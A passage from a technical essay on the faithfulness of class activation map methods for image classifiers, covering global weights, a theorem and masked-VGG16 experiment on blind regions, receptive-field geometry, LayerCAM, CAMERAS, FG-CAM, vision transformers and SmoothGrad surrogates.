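| Cell | Activation | Weight in the head | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top (first dog) | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom (second dog) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

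The class score is 10, and the first dog accounts for all of it. The feature map's weight is the average gradient, $(2+1+0)/3 = 1$, in Grad-CAM, $10/10 = 1$ in XGrad-CAM, and $(10-0)/10 = 1$ in Ablation-CAM. Score-CAM and Opti-CAM also use 1, because a softmax over a single feature map always gives 1. Grad-CAM++ has a different positive weight, but rescaling the map removes the difference. With only one feature map, Eigen-CAM reproduces that map, up to its sign. All seven methods therefore produce the same map, in which the two dogs are equally bright.

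Each of these weights is a reasonable measure of the feature's importance. Ablation-CAM's is exactly right, because removing the dog detector removes the whole score. The method goes wrong afterwards, when it multiplies every cell by that weight.

The argument holds for any number of feature maps. If two cells have the same activation in every feature map, but only one is connected to the output, any method with global weights computes the same sum at both and must colour them alike. If the connected cell made a positive contribution, the map is wrong at one of the two cells. Two real dogs will never produce exactly equal activations, but convolution applies the same filters everywhere, so a feature that detects one dog will often detect the other.

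*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from the dummy axiom, which requires giving no credit to an input that never affects the output. Grad-CAM can violate this axiom when gradients vary across the grid. The paper's remedy is to mask locations of the feature maps and integrate the gradient as the mask goes from a background value to the actual activations, so that each location gets its own value.

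### Expected Grad-CAM and the Shapley account

*Expected Grad-CAM* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024) is designed to fix saturation and builds on integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two inputs. Integrated gradients works well on the single-cell example from the previous section, where the score was $y = 4 - \max(0, 3-a)$ and the gradient at $a = 5$ was zero. Between a baseline of 0 and the actual value of 5, the gradient is 1 up to $a = 3$ and 0 after that. Its average is 3/5, and multiplying by 5 gives 3, which is exactly how much the feature raised the score.

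Expected Grad-CAM draws its baselines from a reference dataset instead of fixing one, and adds random noise to smooth the result. This gives a value $\Phi^k_{ij}$ to replace the ordinary gradient at each cell. The method then averages as before:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \Phi^k_{ij}$$

So the weight is still global. It may measure the feature's overall importance better than Grad-CAM's weight does, particularly when the score is saturated, but it still multiplies activations in parts of the grid that the head never uses. In the three-cell example, the second dog would be as bright as the first.

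*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* interprets the weighting using a cooperative game in which each grid cell is a player and the total payoff is based on the class score. A cell's Shapley value is its average contribution to the payoff over all the orders in which the cells could join the game. Shapley values obey the dummy axiom, so a cell with no connection to the output gets zero.

Computing exact Shapley values would take too long, because the number of possible groups of cells doubles with each extra cell. But for a first-order approximation of the score, a cell's Shapley value is its gradient times its activation, summed over feature maps, which is what HiResCAM computes. Grad-CAM replaces the gradients with their average, so it loses the Shapley property.

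The paper also defends that choice. Gradients in deep networks can be noisy or vanish, while activations reliably keep the spatial structure of the image, so averaging the gradients and keeping the activations in full may preserve more useful content. This reasoning is fair for finding the dogs in a picture but poor for working out which dog the network used, because some of the preserved content may have had no effect on the output.

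The new method in that paper, ShapleyCAM, adds a second-order term to account for interactions between cells. The weight at each cell becomes

$$W^k_{ij} = g^k_{ij} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{l,p,q} A^l_{pq}\,\frac{\partial^2 U}{\partial A^l_{pq}\,\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

where $U$ is the payoff and $g^k_{ij}$ is now its gradient. The paper's payoff is the class score plus the logarithm of the class probability, but the plain score is enough to show how the correction works. Let one feature map have three cells with activations $a = 2$, $b = 2$ and $c = 4$, and let the score be $ab + c = 8$. The gradients are 2, 2 and 1, so gradient times activation credits each cell with 4. These credits add up to 12, more than the score, because $a$ and $b$ each get full credit for a product that needs both of them. The second-order term lowers the weights of $a$ and $b$ from 2 to 1. The credits become 2, 2 and 4,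 which add up to 8.

ShapleyCAM averages the corrected weights over each feature map, so it too uses a global weight for each map. The ShapleyCAM-H variant skips the averaging. At a cell with no connection to the output, the gradient and all the second derivatives are zero, so ShapleyCAM-H leaves that cell blank. The two versions agree at the layer before global average pooling, as Grad-CAM and HiResCAM do.

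An explanation that uses Shapley values can still have the original problem. LIFT-CAM treats whole feature maps, rather than their cells, as the players, so it still estimates one contribution per feature map.

### A theorem about untrained networks

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in a simple random network, Grad-CAM assigns positive scores on average to a region the network cannot see. In this network, a grey-scale image passes through one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU and max-pooling. A single linear layer then turns the pooled values into a class score. The feature maps have $h \times w$ cells before pooling and $h' \times w'$ after it, with $h'$ even.

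The theorem assumes that all weights from the bottom half of the pooled grid are zero. The filter values and the remaining weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, which resembles a network before training. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps just before pooling. If there are more than 20 filters, its expected value at any cell satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L^c_{ij}\right] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m_{ij}\rVert_2$$

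Here $m_{ij}$ is the patch of the image that the filters cover at that cell, and $\lVert m_{ij}\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The right-hand side is positive unless the patch is completely black, even in the blind half.

The proof has four steps:

1. Max-pooling passes each weight's gradient back to one cell, so a feature map's global weight is the sum of its weights in the linear layer, divided by $hw$. Half of those weights are zero and the others are normal with mean zero. The global weight is therefore normal with mean zero and variance $\tau^2 h'w'/(2h^2w^2)$.
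2. The activations depend on the filters but not on the linear layer. Once the filters are fixed, the value at a cell before the ReLU is a sum of independent normal variables, each multiplied by an activation. It is also normal with mean zero, and its variance is positive as long as at least one filter is active at that cell.
3. The final ReLU turns the negative values into zeros and keeps the positive ones. A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ then has a mean of $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is positive.
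4. The last step puts a lower bound on $s$. The squared activations at a cell add up to $V\tau^2\lVert m_{ij}\rVert_2^2/2$ on average, and Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean, shows that the sum is at least half of this with a probability of at least $1 - 20/V$.

For a sense of scale, take a 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit, 100 filters of 5 by 5 pixels and unit variance. The feature maps are 24 by 24 and the pooled maps 12 by 12. The bound is

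$$\frac{80}{10}\times\sqrt{\frac{144}{16\pi}}\times\frac{1}{576}\;\lVert m_{ij}\rVert_2 \;\approx\; 0.0235\,\lVert m_{ij}\rVert_2$$

The exact expectation from the proof is about 0.041 times the norm, so the bound is of the right order of magnitude. The constant matters little because the user will rescale the map anyway. More importantly, the proof doesn't depend on the cell's position, so two equally bright patches have the same expected value even if one lies in the half of the image that the network uses and the other in the half that it doesn't. Averaged over many random networks, the Grad-CAM map shows only how bright each part of the image is.

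The requirement of more than 20 filters comes from Chebyshev's inequality, not from Grad-CAM. The expected value is positive even with a single filter, but the bound is too weak to show it.

The theorem describes an average over random networks. Before the ReLU, the value at an active cell is as likely to be negative as positive, so in any one random network a given blind cell has an even chance of staying blank. The average is positive only because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The theorem is therefore weaker than Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest when they take it to mean that Grad-CAM highlights every part of the image with some activity.

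An untrained network also recognises nothing, so there is little for a map to explain. The paper justifies studying one by citing work in which networks stay close to their initial weights during training, but this happens only under certain conditions. Training could reduce or increase the error. If a class score comes to rely on features that detect dogs, their global weights will tend to be positive instead of random, and a dog in the blind region would light up in the map more reliably than the theorem predicts.

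### A trained network with a blind region

To find out what happens after training, Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG16, a network with five blocks of convolutional layers followed by three dense layers. They removed the last max-pooling layer, which left 256 feature maps on a 14 by 14 grid. In the first dense layer, they held all the weights from the bottom nine rows of that grid at zero throughout training, so only the top five rows could affect the output.

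The blind region covers a smaller share of the image than nine rows out of 14, because cells in the fifth row have large receptive fields that extend well below their corresponding part of the image. Tracing these fields back through the network shows that the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, have no influence on the output.

The masked network chose the right class for 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. (One caption in the paper swaps the two networks' figures.) The right class was among the masked network's top five guesses for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% for the unmasked one. The paper attributes the small loss to the object usually being near the centre of ImageNet photographs. So the masked network is a reasonably good classifier, and nobody trained it to mislead an explanation method. In an earlier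 attack, by contrast, Heo, Joo and Moon fine-tuned networks specifically to make their Grad-CAM maps unreliable.

The test images needed something in the blind region that Grad-CAM might highlight. Two datasets of 100 images each, one image for each of 100 animal classes, provide it:

- STACK-MIX joins two ImageNet validation photographs of the same class. The top 170 pixel rows come from one photograph and the bottom 54 rows from the other, so there is a visible seam.
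- STACK-GEN avoids the seam by using the image generator DALL·E 3, prompted through ChatGPT for a photo of one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind. The researchers cropped the results so that one animal lay mostly inside the blind region.

For each image they computed a map for the class that the network predicted and enlarged it to 224 by 224 pixels. They then divided the L2 norm of the map inside the blind region by the L2 norm of the whole map. A correct map scores 0. A uniform map, with the same value at every pixel, would score $\sqrt{54/224}$, or about 49 after multiplying by 100. These are the mean scores, also multiplied by 100:

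| Method | How it sets the weights | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | gradient at each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | score of the masked image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | fall in score without the feature map | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | average gradient, weighted by activation | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | weighted sum of positive gradients | 28.8 | 28.5 |
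| Opti-CAM | optimised mask | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | first principal direction | 51.7 | 55.8 |

HiResCAM was certain to score zero, because the gradient is zero at every disconnected cell. The other methods could also have scored close to zero if the class's features had hardly responded to the second animal, or if positive and negative terms had cancelled. Their scores were not close to zero, and they agreed closely across the two datasets even though only one has an artificial seam.

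### How to read the scores

The scores are ratios of L2 norms, so they are larger than the corresponding shares of squared intensity. A map that scores 22.7 has about 5% of its total squared intensity in the blind region, compared with 24% for a uniform map, which has no information about the image. By this measure, Grad-CAM puts much less in the blind region than a uniform map does, but still enough to mislead someone who sees the second animal highlighted.

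Some of the gap between Grad-CAM and a uniform map may come from the images. In STACK-MIX, the bottom strip is the bottom of a photograph, so it may show feet and ground instead of a face, and features that detect faces would respond weakly there regardless of the method. But the test also puts an animal of the right class in the region the network cannot see, and an ordinary photograph with grass there might give a lower score. The figures are best read as the result of a deliberately hard test, not as the typical error of a Grad-CAM map.

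The measure is also lenient in that it counts only the bottom 54 pixel rows, which lie under roughly the last three or four rows of the grid. It doesn't penalise a method for colour on the disconnected cells above them, because some of the pixels there can still affect the output through the fifth row.

Eigen-CAM scores close to a uniform map, as one would expect, because the mask is in the head and Eigen-CAM never uses the head. Given the same feature maps, it would produce the same map with or without the mask. Yet Bany Muhammad and Yeasin found that Eigen-CAM located objects better than Grad-CAM on an ordinary VGG-16, with an error rate of 47.67% against 56.51%. A method can evidently locate objects well without using any information about how the classifier reaches its decision.

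Opti-CAM's high score probably stems from its objective. Pixels in the blind region can't change the score of the masked image, so darkening them barely improves the objective. The optimiser may settle on any mix of feature maps that reveals the first animal, whether or not it also reveals the second.

Positive weights alone don't explain the high scores of Grad-CAM++ and Opti-CAM, because Score-CAM also has only positive weights and has the lowest score apart from HiResCAM. They may still contribute, since a method that never subtracts a feature map can't cancel colour in the blind region. Score-CAM's low score may come from the way it measures importance. If a feature map is active mainly in the blind region, using it as a mask hides most of the useful part of the image, so the class score is low and the feature map gets little weight. Taimeskhanov and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

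Small differences in the table are weak evidence for ranking the methods. Scores on STACK-MIX vary widely between images, with a reported spread of 13.4 for Grad-CAM and 9.0 for XGrad-CAM. If these are standard deviations, the means over 100 images are uncertain by about 1 point each, and the order of Ablation-CAM, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM could be chance. The gap between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ is too large to be chance, and so is the gap between zero and the score of any of the seven methods.

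Because these methods share a flaw, comparing several of them is a weak safeguard. MetaCAM, by Kaczmarek and colleagues, adds up the maps from several CAM methods and keeps only the pixels with the highest totals. They reason that a region one method highlights by mistake will drop out if the others don't highlight it. This works for errors specific to one method. In the three-cell example, however, seven methods highlight the second dog, so a majority vote would keep it. An ensemble drawn mainly from methods with global weights will tend to keep the errors they share.

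### Networks with other heads

The experiment used one kind of network, trained with one mask. That network's dense layers have a separate weight for every cell, so some cells can be disconnected while others stay connected. Taimeskhanov and colleagues argue that the theorem's single linear layer is realistic because most networks since ResNet have ended in one. But a ResNet's global average pooling gives every cell of a feature map the same weight, so a standard ResNet has no disconnected cells at its last convolutional layer. Neither the theorem nor the experiment gives a reason to distrust Grad-CAM at that layer.

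They name ResNet-like networks and LayerCAM as subjects for future work. A shorter version, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2025), repeats the theorem and the table without new experiments.

If a ResNet's pooling layer were modified to average only the top $n$ of the grid's $Z$ cells, the algebra suggests that a test would find Grad-CAM drawing the same map as if the network had used every cell. The gradient of feature map $k$ would be $w^c_k/n$ at the top cells and zero at the cells below. Grad-CAM would average these gradients to $w^c_k/Z$, the same weight it would get if all the cells were pooled, and multiply the whole feature map by it.

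## How precisely does a coarse grid locate the evidence in the image?

For a linear head, HiResCAM gives the exact contribution of every cell. But reading its heatmap over a photograph also requires assuming that each cell describes the pixels directly beneath it and that interpolation gives the correct values between cell centres. Either assumption can fail even when every value on the grid is correct.

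### Enlarging a 7 by 7 grid

In the earlier example of a 7 by 7 grid over a 224-pixel image, each cell spans 32 pixels in each direction. Bilinear enlargement places the cell's value at the centre of its square and blends it with its neighbours' values in between. Suppose that one interior cell has the value $v$ and all the others are zero. A pixel at a horizontal distance $d_x$ and a vertical distance $d_y$ from that cell's centre then gets

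$$v\left(1-\frac{|d_x|}{32}\right)\left(1-\frac{|d_y|}{32}\right)$$

as long as both distances are below 32, and zero otherwise. The cell therefore colours 64 by 64 pixels, four times its own area. The colour has faded to half at the middle of each side of the cell's square and to a quarter at its corners. About 44% of the total brightness lies outside the square.

In *CAMERAS*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues calculate that interpolation produces 99.9% of the values in such a heatmap. The brightness can peak only at the centres of the 49 grid cells. At the border, the colour stays constant from the outermost centres to the edge of the image. Brightness also takes 32 pixels to fade from full to zero, so the map can't follow the outline of an ear, even when the glow seems to fit it well.

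The order of the ReLU and the enlargement also affects the picture. Take two neighbouring cells with values of 1 and −3. Grad-CAM applies the ReLU first, so the colour fades to zero over the full 32 pixels between the two centres. If the software enlarged the signed grid first, the value would cross zero after only 8 pixels. Both pictures come from the same grid, and nothing in the network determines which is right.

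### How far a cell's receptive field extends

Interpolation would matter less if each cell depended only on the pixels beneath it. In fact, late cells depend on much more of the image. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of the receptive field for a network with a single path from input to output:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

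Here $k_l$ is the filter width in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its filter moves at each step. A layer widens the field more when earlier layers have larger strides, because each of its steps then covers more pixels. In VGG-16, the field starts at 1 pixel, the convolutions in the five blocks add 4, 8, 24, 48 and 96, and the pooling layers add 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The field is therefore 212 pixels wide for each cell of the 7 by 7 grid after the last pooling layer. The last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, with cells 16 pixels wide and fields 196 pixels wide.

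For ResNet-50, Araujo and colleagues report a theoretical receptive field of 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the image, so each of the 49 cells can in principle depend on every pixel. That field alone gives no reason to associate a cell with one part of the image over another.

The centre of the field is a better guide to location, but it need not lie at the centre of the cell's square. Convolutional networks usually surround their inputs with extra zeros, called padding, so that the grids don't shrink at every layer. If $S$ is the product of all the strides and $P$ is the total padding on the left, measured in image pixels, then cell $u$ has its centre at

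$$c_u = uS - P + \frac{r-1}{2}$$

counting both cells and pixels from zero. With the published values of $r$, $S$ and $P$, the formula gives these positions for the first cell:

| Network | Width of receptive field | Centre of the first cell's field | Centre after enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 212 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| MobileNet v1 | 315 | 31 | 15.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 483 | 2 | 15.5 |

The enlargement is correctly aligned for VGG-16. For this version of ResNet-50, it draws every cell 13.5 pixels too far right and down. For MobileNet, it draws them 15.5 pixels too far left and up, almost half a cell. Other implementations pad differently and have other offsets. An error of this size hardly matters for a dog that fills the picture, but it could put the highlight beside a small object.

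Cells near the border also cover less of the image, because part of their receptive field is padding. In VGG-16, the top-left cell's field runs from pixel −90 to pixel 121 both horizontally and vertically, so only about a third of its area is image and the rest is padding. Of the 49 cells, only the central one has its whole field inside the image. Filters near the border can respond to the artificial edge between the image and the zeros, and the heatmap assigns that response to real pixels.

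### Where in the field the influence lies

Pixels in a cell's receptive field don't all influence the cell equally. A pixel near the centre is connected to the cell by many paths through the network, while a pixel at the edge has very few. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measures influence as the derivative of a cell's activation with respect to each pixel, and defines the effective receptive field as the area where this influence isn't negligible.

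In the simplest case, a one-dimensional stack of $n$ convolutional layers has filters two pixels wide, all weights equal to one and no ReLU. The influence of the pixel at position $t$ (counting from zero) on a cell is the number of paths between them, which is the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{t}$. With ten layers, the cell's receptive field is 11 pixels wide, and there are 252 paths from the central pixel but one from the pixel at each end.

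For large $n$, these numbers form a bell curve. With filters of width $k$, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

For 20 layers with filters of width 3, the effective receptive field has a standard deviation of about 3.7 pixels. Two standard deviations on either side of the centre cover about 15 pixels, while the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide. The theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, $n$, but the effective field grows only in proportion to $\sqrt n$.

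The variance of the gradient has the same shape when the weights are random. With ReLUs, the derivation requires extra independence assumptions, but simulated networks still gave nearly bell-shaped results. Trained networks are harder to analyse, so Luo and colleagues measured two. In one, a ResNet trained to label every part of a street scene, cells in the top layer had a theoretical receptive field of 505 pixels. Their effective field grew from about 100 pixels across before training to about 150 after.

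This gives some support for drawing a cell's value over the centre of its field, where the average influence is greatest. But the cells of this network were 16 pixels wide, so the effective field spanned about nine cells, while bilinear enlargement spreads a cell's value across only two. The enlarged map would colour pixels beyond the cell's own square but leave most of the pixels that influence it uncoloured. The ratio will differ in other networks. An average over many inputs also can't locate the evidence in one photograph, where a cell may be active because of something well away from the centre.

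### When the blank area is too large

The masked VGG16 from the previous section shows how this can distort a map that is correct on the grid. HiResCAM scored a perfect zero on that network, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that its heatmaps were blank well beyond the blind region. The heatmaps were zero from pixel row 89 down, which is 61% of the image, while the network was blind to only 24%.

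The geometry accounts for both figures. The fifth row of cells, the lowest one connected to the output, is centred 72 pixels from the top of the image, and bilinear enlargement spreads its colour another 16 pixels, to row 88. But the receptive fields of those cells are 196 pixels wide and extend down to row 170. The 82 rows in between, 37% of the image, can influence the class score, but HiResCAM can never colour them.

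The comparison probably overstates the practical error, since the influence of these rows should fade towards row 170. But HiResCAM's guarantee covers only each cell's contribution, not which pixels made the cell active. A map that highlights a dog's head and leaves its body blank therefore doesn't show that the network ignored the body, though a user might read it that way.

### What an earlier layer gains and loses

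One remedy is to take the map from an earlier layer, where the cells and their receptive fields are smaller. After the second pooling layer of VGG-16, the grid is 56 by 56, and each cell spans 4 pixels and has a receptive field 16 pixels wide. If a user applied HiResCAM to the masked network at this layer, the disconnected cells would force only the bottom 58 pixel rows to be blank, or 26% of the image, which is close to the true 24%.

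Earlier layers are harder to use because their features are less specific to a class. An edge detector responds to the outlines of both a cat and a dog, so a single weight for its whole feature map highlights both animals or neither. The gradient at each cell could in principle separate the edges that support "cat" from the others, but it becomes erratic as it passes back through many more ReLUs and pooling layers. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) attributes the noisy maps that gradient-based CAM methods produce at intermediate layers to these erratic, or "shattered", gradients.

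Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, measured the deterioration on VGG-16 with 2,000 ImageNet images. They kept the half of each image that a map rated most important, blurred the rest, and recorded the percentage by which the probability of the class fell, counting any rise as zero. A lower average drop is better:

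| Layer | Grid | Receptive field | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | LayerCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth pooling | 14 × 14 | 100 | 44.53 | 32.63 | 24.25 |
| Third pooling | 28 × 28 | 44 | 72.89 | 51.24 | 27.32 |
| Second pooling | 56 × 56 | 16 | 83.80 | 57.06 | 30.76 |

Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, which use global weights, get much worse as the grid gets finer. LayerCAM, which keeps a separate weight for each cell, worsens less. The figures measure faithfulness only indirectly, because blurring half an image creates an unusual input. Still, the differences between the methods are large. The comparison starts at the fourth pooling layer, so it doesn't show whether any of these finer maps is better than the ordinary 7 by 7 one.

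HiResCAM's guarantee for linear heads doesn't extend to earlier layers. In a network of convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling with no biases, gradient times activation still adds up to the class score at every layer, but the map can divide that score wrongly among the cells.

### LayerCAM

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed *LayerCAM* to produce maps precise enough to outline objects, using networks trained only on image labels. For a single layer, the map is HiResCAM's with the negative gradients set to zero. They combine maps from several depths, taking the object's rough position from the late layers and the detail from the early ones. They report better results than earlier methods at locating objects and at segmentation, which labels each pixel. A map scores well on these tests if it covers the object, even if the network did not use all of it.

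*CG-Fusion CAM* (2024) found the early maps less useful. In images of damage sites, LayerCAM broke single sites into scattered pieces and under-activated large sites in early layers, so segmentation could miss them. The maps could still be faithful to the network, since it may have relied on scattered parts of the damage.

LayerCAM has no general guarantee, and its maps lose the summing property when it discards negative gradients. But like HiResCAM, it gives zero to any cell with no connection to the output, at any layer.

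### CAMERAS

Instead of moving to an earlier layer, CAMERAS enlarges the input. Jalwana and colleagues wanted to keep the last layer's sensitivity to class without its coarse grid. The method works as follows:

1. Enlarge the image in several steps, up to about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and run each copy through the network.
2. Discard any copy for which the predicted class has changed.
3. For the remaining copies, resize the last layer's feature maps and gradients to the size of the original image.
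4. Average the feature maps over the copies, and average the gradients separately.
5. Multiply the two averages at each pixel, add the products over the feature maps and apply a ReLU.

At the largest size, a ResNet's grid has about 31 cells in each direction, and each cell covers roughly 7 pixels of the original image instead of 32. The receptive fields shrink in the same proportion, so the larger size helps with both assumptions.

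The main test was the pointing game, which counts how often the brightest point of a map falls on the object. With ResNet-50 on COCO, CAMERAS succeeded 69.9% of the time and Grad-CAM 57.3%. On PASCAL VOC, the figures were 94.2% and 90.4%. With VGG-16, the two methods differed little, and Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on PASCAL VOC, at 86.6% against 86.2%.

Jalwana and colleagues credit part of the method's success to the detail in the gradients. This is doubtful for a standard ResNet-50, where global average pooling leaves no spatial detail in the last layer's gradients. The large improvement on this network must then come from the enlarged inputs. A finer grid also has an advantage in the pointing game regardless of how faithful the map is, because the peak of a coarse map has only 49 possible positions and will often miss a small object.

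Another of their experiments tests the highlighted pixels more directly. They added adversarial noise to images and penalised any noise outside the regions CAMERAS highlighted. This reduced the size of the noise by 56.5% on average, while ResNet-50 still gave the wrong answer with 99.99% confidence. The highlighted pixels evidently had a strong effect on the output. But the comparison was with an unrestricted attack, so it doesn't show that CAMERAS found those pixels better than a coarse map would have.

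CAMERAS gives two lemmas, both only about interpolation. Bilinear enlargement is more accurate when the original grid is closer in size to the target, so the average error over several grids is no worse than the error of the coarsest. This assumes that the maps from all the copies approximate one ideal map. But a dog in an enlarged copy is several times its usual size, and the network may recognise it by different features. The check in step 2 ensures only that the label stays the same. The final map reflects a mixture of computations on different inputs, and the lemmas don't show that this mixture matches the computation on the original image.

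### FG-CAM

FG-CAM, the method that Qiu, Jin and Zhang propose, traces credit back through the network instead of laying the grid over the image. It starts with an ordinary CAM method at the last layer but keeps the weighted feature maps separate. It then passes their values back one layer at a time, using a rule from an older method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). If unit $j$ in the later layer has credit $I_j$, unit $i$ in the layer before it receives

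$$I_i = \sum_j \frac{w^+_{ij}\,x_i}{\sum_{i'} w^+_{i'j}\,x_{i'}}\, I_j$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w^+_{ij}$ is its weight to unit $j$, with negative weights set to zero. Suppose that a later unit has a credit of 10 and three inputs, each with an activation of 1 and with weights of 3, 2 and −4. The inputs receive 6, 4 and 0. The total stays at 10, but the third input, which reduced the later unit's activation from 5 to 1, appears to have had no effect.

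With FG-CAM, the average drop for Grad-CAM's weights hardly changes with depth. It is 18.69 at the fourth pooling layer, 19.55 at the third and 19.65 at the second. When FG-CAM carries the map down to the pixels, the average drop is 16.81, compared with 25.48 for LRP alone. These are good results, and FG-CAM deals with the first assumption more directly than LayerCAM or CAMERAS do, because credit can reach any pixel in a cell's receptive field.

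FG-CAM doesn't correct the Grad-CAM weights it starts from. If Grad-CAM assigns importance to a dog in the blind region, FG-CAM passes that importance down to the dog's pixels, and the false highlight becomes sharper. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that global weights introduce noise, which spreads as the resolution increases. Their denoising step keeps only the strongest patterns in the weighted feature maps, those with the largest 10% of the singular values. At the fourth pooling layer, this increased the share of the map inside the object's bounding box from 51% to 67%. But the score on a test that removes and restores pixels in order of importance fell slightly, from 0.506 to 0.491, so concentrating the map on the object evidently didn't make it a better guide to what the network used.

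FG-CAM has no proof of faithfulness either. One untested modification that follows from the algebra is to start from HiResCAM's values instead of global weights. In the masked network, every disconnected cell would then begin with zero credit, and the other cells would pass credit only along real connections. No credit could reach the blind 24% of the image, but some could reach the rows between 89 and 170. The rule for dividing credit would still ignore negative weights.

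### Token positions in vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of the image, often 16 by 16 pixels, by a vector called a token. A 224-pixel image gives a 14 by 14 grid of tokens, which a user can treat as feature maps and enlarge in the usual way. But each attention layer mixes information between positions. In simplified form, it updates token $x_i$ to

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\, V x_j$$

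where $V$ is a learned matrix and the weights $a_{ij}$ depend on the content of the image. A token can take most of its new information from the opposite corner after a single layer. The path-counting argument for convolutional networks doesn't carry over, because attention has no built-in preference for nearby positions. The first term carries the token's own content forward, so a late token may still describe its own patch, but the architecture doesn't require it to.

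Suppose the token for a patch of sky has received information about a dog elsewhere in the picture, and a linear head computes the class score from the tokens. HiResCAM would correctly credit that token, but the enlarged heatmap would highlight the sky.

Many transformers, including the one that Bin Zaqy and Bent studied, read the class from an extra token that belongs to no patch. After the last attention layer, the patch tokens no longer affect the score, so their gradients are zero and both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give a blank map. The user has to take the map from before that layer. At least one round of attention then lies between the tokens and the score, so the proof for linear heads doesn't apply.

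## In what sense does a smooth map explain a different function?

Each distortion so far comes from one step of Grad-CAM. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue more broadly that a method whose maps are smoother than the vanilla gradient in effect replaces the network with a smoother function, the surrogate, and explains the surrogate instead. An accurate map of the surrogate may therefore misdescribe the network. The argument is clearest for SmoothGrad, because its surrogate has a simple formula.

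### SmoothGrad explains a blurred network

Let $f(x)$ be the class score for an image $x$. SmoothGrad's average over $n$ copies of the image, each with its own random noise $\varepsilon_i$, is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x+\varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The user chooses $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues found that setting $\sigma$ to 10% to 20% of the range of input values generally worked well, though the best level varied between images.

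The order of averaging and differentiating doesn't matter, so an average of gradients is also the gradient of an average. With many copies,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\right] = \nabla \tilde f(x), \qquad \tilde f(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x+\varepsilon)\right]$$

The surrogate $\tilde f$ scores an image by averaging the network's scores for noisy copies of that image. This blurs the network's score function, much as blurring a photograph averages the colours of neighbouring pixels. A SmoothGrad map is the vanilla gradient of $\tilde f$.

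Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, derive the same blur by assuming that the network responds linearly to a spread of inputs, which they admit is a strong assumption. SmoothGrad doesn't require it, because the average and the derivative can be exchanged for any ordinary ReLU network.

SmoothGrad blurs by design. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the result as slightly less precise locally but much clearer, because the noise in the gradients cancels while the main signal remains. It is still unclear whether the part that cancels is noise or a real property of the network.

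The blurred network also depends on some inputs that aren't valid images. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it pushes some pixels outside the valid range. A pure white pixel leaves the range in half of the noisy samples. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the grain that remains in SmoothGrad maps to this out-of-range noise, and reports that it makes up as much as 12.62% of the noise. An implementation can clip the noisy images to the valid range, but the noise then depends on the image, and the map is no longer exactly the gradient of $\tilde f$.

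*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups SmoothGrad with NoiseGrad and FusionGrad. NoiseGrad adds the noise to the network's weights, so its surrogate is an average over many slightly different networks. FusionGrad combines SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad.

### A function with a small ripple

A function of one variable is enough to show how much blurring can change a gradient. Let

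$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(30x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 3\cos(30x)$$

The graph is a straight line with a ripple of height 0.1, and its slope runs from −2 to 4. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 multiplies the ripple by $e^{-4.5}$, or about 0.011:

$$\tilde f(x) \approx x + 0.0011\sin(30x), \qquad \tilde f'(x) \approx 1 + 0.033\cos(30x)$$

The smoothed slope stays between 0.97 and 1.03. The two functions never differ by more than 0.1, yet their slopes differ by almost 3 in places. For about 39% of inputs, the real slope is negative and the smoothed slope is positive, so SmoothGrad would wrongly indicate that a slight increase in $x$ raises the score.

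Which slope is the better guide depends on the size of the change. Start at $x = \pi/30$, where the real slope is −2, and increase $x$ by three different amounts:

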